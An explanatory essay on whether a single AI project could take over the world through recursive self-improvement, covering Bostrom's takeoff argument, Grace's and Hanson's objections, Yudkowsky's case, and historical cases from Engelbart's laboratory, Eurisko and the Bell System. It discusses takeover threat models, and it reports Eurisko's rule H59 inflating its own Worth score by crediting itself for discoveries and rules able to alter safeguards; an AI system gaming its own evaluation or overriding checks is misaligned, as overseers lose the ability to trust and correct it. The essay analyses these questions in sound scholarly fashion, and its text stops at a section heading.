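# Why no single project has taken over the world by improving itself, and whether AI could

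## The question and the argument behind it

An intelligence explosion is rapid, accelerating growth in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI). A system improves itself or designs a better successor, and the improved system makes the next improvement faster. The mathematician I. J. Good described the possibility in 1965. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined it at length and argued that a single project might go through such an explosion alone, leave the rest of the world behind, and become able to rule it. Growth of this kind inside one project is called a local takeoff.

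Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, did not find the argument convincing. Bostrom expects people to put more and more effort into AI as it reaches human ability, and he expects that effort to help set off the explosion. He uses the term "optimization power" for the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality, whoever supplies it. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), one of her weekly posts for the group, Grace wrote, "Optimization power applied to different projects increases all the time and this doesn't happen." Her remark raises the questions of why no project has taken over the world by improving itself and whether anything about AI would change that.

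### What would count as taking over the world

A project could take over by outproducing everyone else or by becoming strong enough to overpower them. Bostrom calls either position a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world if it chose to. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also take much more than the power to destroy, since the holder may have to be safe from every attack that rivals can mount now or learn to mount later.

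One estimate in the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, since a billion dollars times 10,000 is ten trillion. A 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

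Another participant thought this asked for too much. A project could pick a narrower target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or it could steal wealth faster than the world creates it. A third cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men defeated millions, and was told that those victories owed much to epidemics and large numbers of local allies. Christiano thought that the possibility of theft counted against the project. AI looked better suited to production than to war, so he thought someone was more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to loot the world and get away with it. He conceded that if AI research went abruptly from a small part of the economy to the most valuable part, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources at the old prices might hold 90% at the new ones. He considered that unlikely, and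 less likely the more clearly people saw it coming.

### Bostrom's argument, step by step

Bostrom models the growth of a system's intelligence with one equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

The rate of progress equals effort divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve further. Doubling effort therefore doubles the rate of progress if recalcitrance stays the same, but has no effect if recalcitrance also doubles. This equation is true by definition, so using it to predict progress requires assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance will change.

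Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be high or to rise for most ways of raising intelligence. For instance, people put vast effort into making organizations work better, yet the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. He thinks AI may be easier to improve. Researchers might be missing only one last insight. A system that could read quickly might absorb the whole internet, and its owners could make it many times larger by buying more hardware.

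Bostrom expects optimization power to rise in two stages. First, a machine of human ability attracts interest and money. Then the project reaches what he calls the crossover, the point after which it improves mainly through its own outputs rather than the work of others. He expects recursive self-improvement to follow, in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next. He classifies takeoffs as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) or slow (decades or centuries), and concludes that a fast or moderate one is likely.

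Grace laid out this argument in ten steps. She added steps 4, 5 and 8 because the argument seems to rely on them, although Bostrom does not state them. "Superintelligence" here means an ability radically beyond that of humans.

1. Growth in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. The recalcitrance of AI research will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
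3. Optimization power spent on AI research will increase after AI reaches human level.
4. (Added.) The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance will stay similarly high for a while before crossover.
5. (Added.) Either a high ratio before crossover will produce explosive growth, or crossover is close.
6. So human-level AI will reach crossover within minutes to years.
7. After crossover, optimization power will climb ever faster, in line with the AI's own growing capacity.
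8. (Added.) Recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.
9. So an AI at crossover will reach superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. So human-level AI will probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

Grace objects to step 5, which she considers the most controversial. She grants that interest in AI will bring in more effort, but argues that this is not enough to expect a project so large that it rivals the whole world in producing useful inputs for itself. That would require either an unusually large increase in effort or an unusually close crossover. Bostrom doesn't estimate either, and his qualitative reasons don't distinguish AI from other technologies. Grace claims only that the case for his conclusion is insufficient, not that the conclusion is false.

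Grace also doubted that recalcitrance would be low. She expected developers to have used up the one-off gains from reading and hardware before a machine reached human level. A machine that could read at great speed would already have read most of the internet by then, and the project would already have bought any extra hardware that was cheap and useful. Events have since supported her view about reading, because developers trained language models on huge amounts of web text while the models were still far below human ability. She thought a last missing insight was conceivable, but that large ones were rare and that an optimist about any other project could equally hope for one.

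Grace also quickly checked whether a surge of effort speeds up a technology. She chose renewable energy as her example before looking at the data. Public funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, after the oil crisis, and then fell back. Technical progress showed surprisingly little relation to this funding, and some of the progress curves were almost straight. The example fits poorly with the idea that a surge of investment promptly speeds up progress, but it is only one case, which Grace says she did not look into further, and public money is only part of the effort that goes into a technology.

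### How near is crossover?

Grace's example of crossover is Google. Suppose its engineers make search 10% faster to use. Google's own staff also use search, so the company's work speeds up a little. If they spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, or a couple of minutes a day, they save 0.05% of their time. The next improvement then comes 1.0005 times as fast as the last one. This feedback would take a very long time to produce a significant speedup.

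The result depends on how much of the staff's work the product helps with. If that share is *s*, and each new version cuts the time spent on it by 10%, the staff work 1/(1 − 0.1*s*) times as fast after one version as they did at the start. After *n* versions they work 1/((1 − *s*) + *s* × 0.9^*n*) times as fast. However good the product gets, the speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − *s*), because the rest of the work takes as long as before.

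| Share of work the product helps with | Speed after one improvement | Speed after ten | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0005 | 1.003 | 1.005 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.48 | 2 |
| 95% | 1.10 | 2.62 | 20 |

Even a product that helps with half of the staff's work can at most double their speed. The writer Kevin Kelly makes a related objection to Bostrom, that faster thinking will not speed up progress all that much because progress will soon have to wait for slower processes. Feedback becomes powerful only when the product helps with nearly all of the work. Grace imagines a Google that organizes its employees' thoughts, coordinates their meals and drives their cars. Improving all of those services by 10% at once might make the employees close to 10% more productive, and that Google would have reached crossover. She finds this fairly hard to picture, and thinks it is probably even harder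 to picture for other projects.

The size of the outside world matters too. Grace sketched a model of two projects, each starting at a tenth of the size of the world and growing at the same initial pace. The project that supplies all of its own inputs takes off much sooner and more abruptly. The one that starts out relying mostly on the world's contributions does not reach crossover until it has grown as large as the world. In *Superintelligence 7* she added that if most of a project's improvement comes from outside before crossover, the outside is presumably improving about as fast as the project.

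A project can pass crossover without running away. Crossover concerns the share of improvement that comes from inside the project, while runaway growth depends on how much further improvement each improvement brings, and how soon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best-known defender of the fast takeoff, makes this point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. If *k* were one half for AI, one unit of improvement would bring another half, then a quarter, then an eighth. All the improvement after the first unit would come from the system itself, but the gains would keep shrinking and the total would never exceed two units.

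When *k* is above one, growth continues, but it can be slow. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago in 1942 had a *k* of 1.0006. Its neutron count doubled every two minutes, and his team shut it down after 28 minutes. The doubling was that slow because a small fraction of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. In a bomb, *k* might be about 2.3.

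Bostrom's equation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that after crossover, optimization power grows in proportion to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows like money at compound interest, with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly, and if recalcitrance rises faster than that, growth slows down. The doubling time shrinks only if recalcitrance falls or optimization power grows more than proportionally, so the argument depends heavily on step 8, one of the premises Grace had to add. Economists and AI researchers have since built fuller models of AI that improves AI. Grace asked her readers why anyone should expect intelligence to explode when invested money, which also produces more of itself, grows at a steady rate. The best answer she got was that improving one's own mind is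 an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth would itself look explosive to somebody from a premodern society.

### Hanson's objection: the rest of the world is also trying

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated this with Yudkowsky on a shared blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange as a book. "Foom" is their word for the sudden jump. Hanson returned to the argument in 2014, in response to Bostrom.

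He starts from the premise that a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources can overtake the world only by innovating faster than everyone else put together. Everyone else is already trying as hard as they can to innovate, so the project would need some special advantage. Feedback alone is not enough. Better software helps programmers write better software, but if it helps programmers outside the project nearly as much as those inside, they all speed up together and the project does not catch up.

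The project might keep its improvements to itself, and then it loses income. Suppose a firm spends $1 billion a year in an industry that spends $1 trillion, and it finds a way to cut costs by 10%. If it uses the method only at home, it saves $100 million. If it sells the method to the whole industry for a tenth of what the buyers save, it earns $10 billion, a hundred times as much, which it can spend on more research. But now its rivals have the method too. Yudkowsky, setting out the view he opposes, compares the seller to Stephen King, who does better by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it in a drawer. (Hanson, for his part, imagined a tool company that hoards everything until it can take over the world, and asked who would invest in it.)

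Hanson also doubts that intelligence is a single thing a project could improve. He defines it as being good at many mental tasks, and he thinks people and machines rely on many specialized parts for this. To become far better at everything, a project would need far better versions of thousands of those parts. He compares Bostrom to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal, and who imagines a blacksmith forging himself an industry and waving it about in the town square.

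Hanson bases his argument on the size of past steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he said that most innovation consists of many small advances with an occasional bigger one, and that the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small part of all citations. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, was a large step, but no larger than the large steps of the previous 70 years of computing. He also put human-level AI at least a century away, a forecast that now looks much too slow. His point about small steps does not depend on that date, though someone who misjudged the pace by so much may also have misjudged the size of the steps.

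### Yudkowsky's case for a fast, local jump

Yudkowsky thinks the comparison with other technologies fails because an AI can improve its own intelligence. People reinvested the compound returns from farming, science and computers in more knowledge and tools, but they could not use them to get bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI can rewrite its own algorithms or move onto more and faster processors, and the better mind then does the next round of work. He therefore expects its growth curve to lie sharply above the human one, and he sees the evolution of the human brain as a sign that the returns do not soon run out.

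He does not accept that the project would have to match seven billion people. Most people are not scientists, and most scientists are working on something else. Those who do work on the problem duplicate each other's efforts, lose time to bureaucracy and think with neurons that fire at most about a hundred times a second. He therefore suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective thinking as civilization applies to the problem.

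Yudkowsky argues that the jump would stay inside one project because there are few leading projects, they keep their research secret, and differences between AI designs make it easier for a program to learn something from scratch than to import it from another program. He also expects a large spike in capacity late in the process. A rival seven days behind might then be so far behind technologically that the leader could shut it down. He also argues that nobody would sell a discovery if the returns were large enough, because the owner of a discovery with immediate returns does better to keep quiet and use it.

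Hanson complained that this meant growth of over twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying that the AI would take some years to reach the critical point, then grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and by more after that. He added that a jump that took two years would serve his argument just as well. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

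Yudkowsky partly conceded the point about locality. Chess programs had improved faster once their programmers shared code, which moved him toward thinking that many AIs might rise together. He has probably had to concede more since, because developers now publish trained models that others download and build on. But his main reason for expecting a local jump was always the size of the returns, and sharing matters little if a leader can finish before anyone has time to copy.

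According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano took over from Hanson in arguing for a gradual takeoff, revisiting some of the old arguments in a 2018 post and adding new ones. On the other side, *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a sharp local takeoff could happen even without recursive self-improvement, because some future kind of AI, unlike today's language models, may need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. In Bostrom's terms, this argument assumes recalcitrance may be very low, and Grace's doubt about the last missing insight applies directly to it.

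### Four questions for every case

During the 2008 debate Hanson drew up a list of what lets one competitor pull far ahead of the others. Early wins that make later wins easier widen the gap, and so does a design that turns on a few crucial choices. Leaks of information, shared standards and antitrust action narrow it. Yudkowsky added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input, and said that this was where he put most of his attention. Most of these things leave traces in the historical record, so the same questions can go to a telephone monopoly, an empire or an AI company:

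- **How much of its own inputs did the project produce?** The answer tells how near it came to crossover.
- **How long did its lead last?** A lead in ideas is the number of advances that the leader holds and has not shared. A lead in time is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present position. A project can hold a great many unshared ideas and still be only months ahead.
- **How did its advances spread?** Diffusion can run through sale, copying, publication, spying or staff who change employers, and some of these routes pay the leader while others do not.
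- **Who stopped it?** Rivals may have caught up, or a government may have stepped in. It is also possible that nobody had to, because the people in charge never tried to take over anything.

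## Two research projects built to improve themselves: Engelbart's laboratory and Eurisko

Most projects improve a product. A few have also tried to improve how they make improvements, and two of these are well documented. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California built computer tools to help its own staff build better tools. Around 1980 Douglas Lenat of Stanford University wrote Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules. Both projects produced remarkable things but did not come near crossover.

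### UberTool

Engelbart was a test case in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson describes progress in tools as a network in which one kind of tool aids another if people use the first to improve the second. If A aids B, B aids C and C aids A, all three can improve together, and they improve fastest when the loop is short and the links are strong. Such bursts of improvement usually end quickly. Hanson counts at most three in human history that had a lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

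Hanson imagines a tool company, UberTool, that keeps its improvements to itself. It has found a set of tools that help improve each other and wants to spend millions on pushing them through a burst of improvement. It will sell a few minor patents but otherwise stay hidden until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The potential gain is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment, but Hanson asked what could persuade anyone that the chance was even that big. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something on the scale of the invention of brains. He added that he would distrust an UberTool whose managers talked about return on investment, because people who believed in the plan would not talk that way.

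### Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson knew of nobody who had come closer to trying this than Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). In a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving complex problems, though he never proposed taking over the world. He saw that computer tools could improve each other in unusually tight loops, and he wanted a team that would use its own tools to make the next ones.

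Engelbart funded his team with money from NASA and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. About 17 researchers were working with him in December 1968, when he showed their system to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The audience saw a mouse, which was new to the public, along with linked text, e-mail and video conferencing.

Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Several of his staff, including Bill English, who had built the first mouse, moved to PARC, Xerox's new research center in Palo Alto. Later in the decade SRI sold what remained of the laboratory to Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

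The laboratory's ideas were far ahead of common practice: most office workers did not have a mouse until the late 1980s or later, and the web arrived in the 1990s. Its lead over other researchers was much shorter, because by 1973 PARC had a working computer with a mouse and a graphical screen, partly thanks to people Engelbart had trained. Engelbart's sponsors lost interest, and his ideas left with his staff or were already public, so no rival or government had to stop him from taking over the world.

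We can only guess how much the tools sped up the group. If they doubled the speed of half of its work, 17 people would have done the work of about 23. That would be an excellent result for office software, but negligible compared with the whole computer industry. Hanson's impression was that the tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools.

The group also relied heavily on outside technology. It wrote its own editor and some of its own programming languages, but it bought its computer from a manufacturer and used an operating system from Berkeley. Improving the editor at SRI did not make the next computer cheaper or faster.

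### "Insufficiently recursive"

Yudkowsky's explanation is that the loop ran through human brains, which the tools did not change. Cutting and pasting text is faster than retyping it, but most of the work of writing is finding good sentences and good arguments. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into the mechanical work of typing, a gain he expected to be 20% would be only 2%. Yudkowsky compares this to a compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. It may become 50% faster, but only once, because a faster compiler is no better at finding further improvements.

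The second part of his explanation is that a group gets most of the progress it uses from the outside world. If it creates only 1% of that progress itself, a 50% gain in its own productivity speeds up the total by just 0.5%. With his illustrative figures of a 2% real gain in productivity and a 1% share of progress created in-house, the laboratory's overall progress speeds up by 0.02%. That is even less than the gain in Grace's example of Google's engineers using their own search engine.

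Bringing more of the supply chain in-house would help, though perhaps not enough. Yudkowsky doubts that Engelbart could have set off runaway growth even if he had made his own chips and electricity, because using computers to make computers did not give a large enough return. He contrasts this with a hypothetical factory that can build anything from atoms, including copies of itself. Such a factory might let its owner conquer the world if it were sent back to 1950, but a modern computer would not, since nobody then could manufacture another one.

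Hanson doubts that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had traveled through time to see a demonstration of modern tools, because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as the few big ones, and these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. When Yudkowsky first suggested that recursion explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not, Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should build on their own gains any better than human tool teams do. He asked what makes a small team of self-improving AI minds plausible if UberTool is implausible.

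Something close to Hanson's time-travel experiment took place in 1968. A thousand professionals saw where computing was going, and the industry still took decades to get there. This fits Hanson's account well, although some of the delay came from waiting for cheaper hardware, which fits Yudkowsky's point about the supply chain. The two explanations are also partly compatible. The thousands of small insights had to come from people because no tool of the time could produce them. Yudkowsky claims that an AI could, but Engelbart's laboratory doesn't test that claim, because people had to think of every improvement made there.

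A third explanation is that few customers wanted a system that was hard to learn. *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* quotes the computer scientist Alan Kay, who said that Engelbart was trying to make a violin and that most people don't want to learn the violin. The essay argues that this applied even to professional users, because employers gain more from smarter machines and cheaper, less skilled operators than from training experts. This may well explain why the full system did not sell, but it doesn't explain why the laboratory failed to pull ahead, since an UberTool doesn't need customers for its best tools if its own staff are willing to learn them.

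In one sense, computing did improve itself, but across the whole world rather than within one project. As Yudkowsky put it, "computer mice did take over the world." Engineers now use computers to design chips that they could not design by hand, and those chips go into the next computers. The gains spread over so many firms and countries that no single firm or country could compound them alone.

### Eurisko: rules that rewrite rules

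Lenat tried to make software do the improving. His first attempt was AM, the Automated Mathematician, finished in 1976. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new ones. One rule recommended looking at extreme examples. AM arrived at the natural numbers, then arithmetic, then the primes, and then Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After about 200 discoveries, it found little of value. The share of its concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to below 10%, and it began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even.

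Lenat concluded that AM needed new rules for the areas it had discovered, since its old ones dealt with sets. So he designed Eurisko to let rules change other rules. It stored every concept as a record with labeled fields, such as a "Worth" score from 0 to 1,000, and stored every rule the same way.

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) follows one such change from start to finish. A rule called H12 had succeeded many times, and a second rule recommended generalizing anything with such a record, so the program added "generalize H12" to its task list. A third rule then found that H12's quick test for relevance joined its conditions with AND, and changed the AND to OR. The new version passed the quick test far more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new rules that would each have prevented the mistake, including one never to replace AND with OR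 in a rule's conditions. Most of the new rules were sure to be too broad, so the program followed each only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. It permanently kept one of them and a variant of another.

Lenat took about six years to get this far. At first, nearly every altered rule was useless or worse. Each rule had two large blocks of program code, an IF part and a THEN part, and some blocks were over a page long. A blind change to a page of code usually breaks it. Lenat gradually split the blocks into dozens of small fields, each with a known purpose, until the average piece had shrunk from 60 lines to three. A change to a three-line piece often made sense. Eurisko eventually helped to invent new fields, but Lenat did most of the redesign that made its self-revision work at all.

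In one run of about 500 hours in elementary mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven were valuable new rules and seven were useful new kinds of field. None of the rules was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Eurisko could also edit its own code, and it occasionally made part of itself faster, but most of its edits were useless or introduced bugs. Lenat hoped it would improve the central procedure that chose what it did next, so he let it change that too, but those changes always led to bugs.

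### The fleet tournaments

Eurisko is famous mainly for designing fleets for the Trillion Credit Squadron tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a space fleet under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship has about 50 adjustable features and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so nobody can try every design. Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game and gave the program a conventional fleet of 20 big ships to start from. Eurisko altered fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules.

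Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and covered in small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships and the enemy lost five in the first exchange of fire, but by the fifth exchange the enemy had none left and Eurisko still had more than 40. Eurisko won the tournament, although neither Lenat nor anyone else connected with the program had played the game before. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a fleet of fast ships that had no armor. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers threatened to end the tournament if he entered and won a third time, so he stayed away.

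Eurisko had found loopholes in the rules, and Lenat was frank that these were not discoveries about naval warfare. Under the 1981 rules, for example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and staffed them with 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

Eurisko ran for 1,300 hours, and every 12 hours or so Lenat went through the results, threw out rules he thought wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. That split is his impression, and it concerns the design of fleets. Eurisko's share of the work of improving itself was surely lower, since Lenat had written the original rules and had spent years making them changeable.

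For four decades outsiders couldn't check any of this, because Lenat kept the code to himself. After he died in 2023, the password protection on his old Stanford files was removed. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes how a search for file names from Lenat's thesis led to both programs in a public archive, along with files on Traveller. Eurisko needed almost no changes to run, and another programmer, seveno4, has since put it online with instructions.

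So Eurisko was a real, working program, which some skeptics had doubted. The find has not otherwise changed the account, and Lenat is still the only source for the 60/40 split. Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of the code or repeated the tournament runs, and repeating them may no longer be possible. Lenat did those runs on a Xerox machine. Someone who later worked for him on Cyc remembers a version that Lenat had been changing continuously for three years on such a machine at PARC, and thinks that version is lost.

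### Why the gains ran out

Lenat came to think that AM had succeeded partly by luck. AM edited short programs in Lisp, a language with close ties to mathematics, so a small edit to the definition of one mathematical idea often produced the definition of another. As the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, the edits stopped producing anything sensible. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) concludes that some of AM's apparent creativity came from the notation Lenat had chosen. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance was low near the starting point and rose as the program moved away from it.

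Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who partly rebuilt both programs, found a more general fault. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) argues that a discovery program keeps going only if it can build new concepts from the ones it has already produced. A program that starts with *n* concepts and combines at most *r* of them at a time can define only about *n*^*r* new ones in one round. If it can reuse those new concepts, the number of possible concepts grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

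AM broke this cycle at its most famous step, from sets to numbers. The rule behind that step produced objects that it could not work on, so AM used it only once. Lenat supplied part of the meaning himself by naming those objects "numbers."

Eurisko had another weakness in how it judged its own work. One of the first rules it wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat could not see why until he watched it run. Whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Rules could change any part of the program, including any safeguard, so Lenat finally had to stop them from changing a small core of code. In another run, a new rule called for deleting all machine-made rules, and by luck Eurisko deleted that rule among the first.

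These failures bear on the argument about Engelbart. Eurisko used rules to improve its rules, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind than Engelbart's mouse is, yet each gain still led to too little further gain. Yudkowsky's explanation holds if Lenat's morning reviews count as part of the loop, since the hardest judgments still went through a human brain. But Eurisko also shows that a program can be free to rewrite itself and lack the knowledge to do it well, which is closer to Hanson's view.

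### Cyc

Lenat drew that second lesson. In Wired's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing in about 1983 that nearly every branch of AI was stuck because its programs lacked common sense. In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand, including millions of facts and rules too obvious to appear in an encyclopedia. He expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments once it knew enough, so he had in effect postponed self-improvement until people had supplied the inputs.

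*Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) reports that the project collected about 30 million assertions and took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, but the breakthrough that was always predicted never came. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI," according to *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016). Hanson had defended the project in 2008 as a reasonable response to what Eurisko had taught Lenat. He later granted that Cyc still did not learn fast, and thought it might need more content, or that Lenat might have collected the wrong content or stored it in the wrong form.

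## The Bell System: a monopoly with the world's leading industrial laboratory

Engelbart depended on sponsors who could lose interest, whereas AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, had a steady income, its own factories, hundreds of thousands of employees and the laboratory that invented the transistor. When Hanson wrote about Engelbart on his blog, Overcoming Bias, one reader suggested that AT&T had been another candidate for taking over the world when Americans could not legally connect anyone else's telephone to its network. AT&T stayed rich for decades without outgrowing the rest of the economy, and the US government broke it up in 1984.

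### How telephone calls paid for research

AT&T headed the Bell System, a group of companies. Its operating companies ran the telephone service and in the mid-1950s owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance facilities and 85% of the local ones. They bought their equipment from AT&T's manufacturing company, Western Electric, which built it using the work of AT&T's research company, Bell Laboratories.

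Telephone subscribers ultimately paid for the research. The operating companies gave AT&T a share of their revenue, part of which supported basic science, and Western Electric paid for much of the development of new equipment. Regulators set telephone rates to cover the system's costs plus a reasonable return on its capital. This gave the laboratory an unusually secure income, but it limited how much AT&T could gain from finding cheaper ways to run the telephone system, because regulators could respond by lowering rates.

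Bell Labs employed 6,000 people in 1950, a third of them scientists and engineers. Nobody knew which sciences would help with telephones, so the laboratory worked on almost all of them. Its staff founded information theory and radio astronomy and developed the solar cell. Even so, they made up only about 1% of American scientists and engineers, and Bell filed about 1% of US patents.

The Bell System therefore made most of its own equipment, but most of the scientific progress it used came from outside. Patent citations give a rough idea of how much its inventions fed back into its own work. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) found that 13% of later patents' citations to Bell patents from 1939 to 1956 came from Bell itself. That is about twice the usual share for a patent's owner, but it means that outsiders did most of the building on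 Bell's work. Telephones, like the search engine in Grace's Google example, probably saved Bell's own researchers little time.

By 1974 the Bell System had a million employees and revenue equal to 1.7% of US GDP. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) notes that this was a larger share than Apple had in 2020. Estimates for earlier years differ. Watzinger and Fackler's team put the share at 1% in 1956, while *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) puts it at 1.9% in 1950. So over roughly two decades of major inventions, Bell's share of the economy either less than doubled or shrank slightly.

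### Selling the transistor

A transistor switches or amplifies an electric current. Vacuum tubes already did this, but they were bulky and often burned out. John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley built the first working transistor at Bell Labs in 1947, and the company quickly understood its importance. AT&T announced the transistor the next year and later taught other companies how to make it, whereas Hanson's imaginary UberTool would have kept it secret.

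In April 1952 more than 100 people from almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on the transistor. They learned manufacturing methods, including know-how that patents do not convey. More than 30 companies then bought licenses, each paying $25,000 in advance against future royalties. Thirty payments come to $750,000, very little for AT&T, which had billions in revenue. AT&T charged a royalty of 5% of a transistor's selling price and cut the rate to 2% in 1953.

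AT&T had a political reason to be generous. The government had filed an antitrust suit against it in 1949, and managers did not want to draw attention to its market power by charging high prices. Its engineers also expected other companies to make better and cheaper transistors that the telephone network could use. This complicates the choice between hoarding and selling that Hanson described, since a seller can also gain from its customers' improvements.

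Companies that licensed the transistor from Bell were soon selling products that used it. Masaru Ibuka took a license in 1953 for Sony, then a young company struggling to survive, and by 1957 it had a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units. Texas Instruments hired Gordon Teal from Bell Labs and also made pocket radios. Jack Kilby, who later co-invented the integrated circuit, learned about transistors on Bell's course. Shockley left Bell to start a company in Palo Alto. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited Bell's licensing and these departures with starting the growth of Silicon Valley.

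To measure the effect of the licensing, Nagler and colleagues compared citations to Bell's transistor patents with citations to other companies' patents from the same year and field that inventors had cited equally often before 1952. Inventions building on the transistor rose sharply once the licensing began, especially in other fields of technology. Companies that attended the symposia had the largest increase in patenting relative to their usual level, but most of the additional patents came from inventors who had not attended. The royalty cut in 1953 made no further difference, so access and know-how seem to have mattered more than the exact price.

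So AT&T's exclusive hold on the transistor lasted about five years. Bell Labs kept inventing, and in 1959 two of its researchers created the MOSFET, the type of transistor used in most modern chips. But by then AT&T was not free to build a computer business on it.

### The 1956 decree

In its 1949 suit, the Justice Department sought to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three companies. The Department of Defense opposed this. The military had relied on Bell Labs for radar during the Second World War, and Bell was now running one of the country's main nuclear weapons laboratories. The attorney general eventually invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do the company no real injury.

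The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order that both agreed to. AT&T was not broken up, but it had to license its existing patents free of charge to nearly everyone and later ones at reasonable rates. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. The decree opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. About 58% of them had their main use outside telecommunications, in industries that AT&T could not enter.

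Watzinger and Fackler's team used the decree to find out whether Bell's patents had been holding others back. They matched 4,533 Bell patents published before 1949 with 70,180 patents owned by others. Each match had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1949. They then counted how often other companies' later patents cited each group.

The two groups of patents were cited at nearly the same rate from 1949 to 1954. Bell's patents began to receive more citations in 1955, after AT&T had offered to settle by licensing all its patents at reasonable rates, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Over those years the decree increased citations by 17%, or about 1,000. The increase was 32% among young and small companies and individual inventors, and about 6% among the rest.

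Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, partly because patent examiners add some of them. The free patents are a more likely cause of the increase in citations than researchers taking Bell's ideas with them when they left. The increase came from inventors with no connection to Bell, while citations by former Bell employees and their collaborators fell.

The decree had almost no effect in telecommunications. Other companies could now use Bell's patents to make telephones, but the operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's equipment. AT&T controlled that market because it owned the lines to the customers, so opening its patents to others did not end its control. But owning telephone lines gave AT&T no comparable control over the markets for cars or machine tools, where many of its patents were also useful.

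### The break-up

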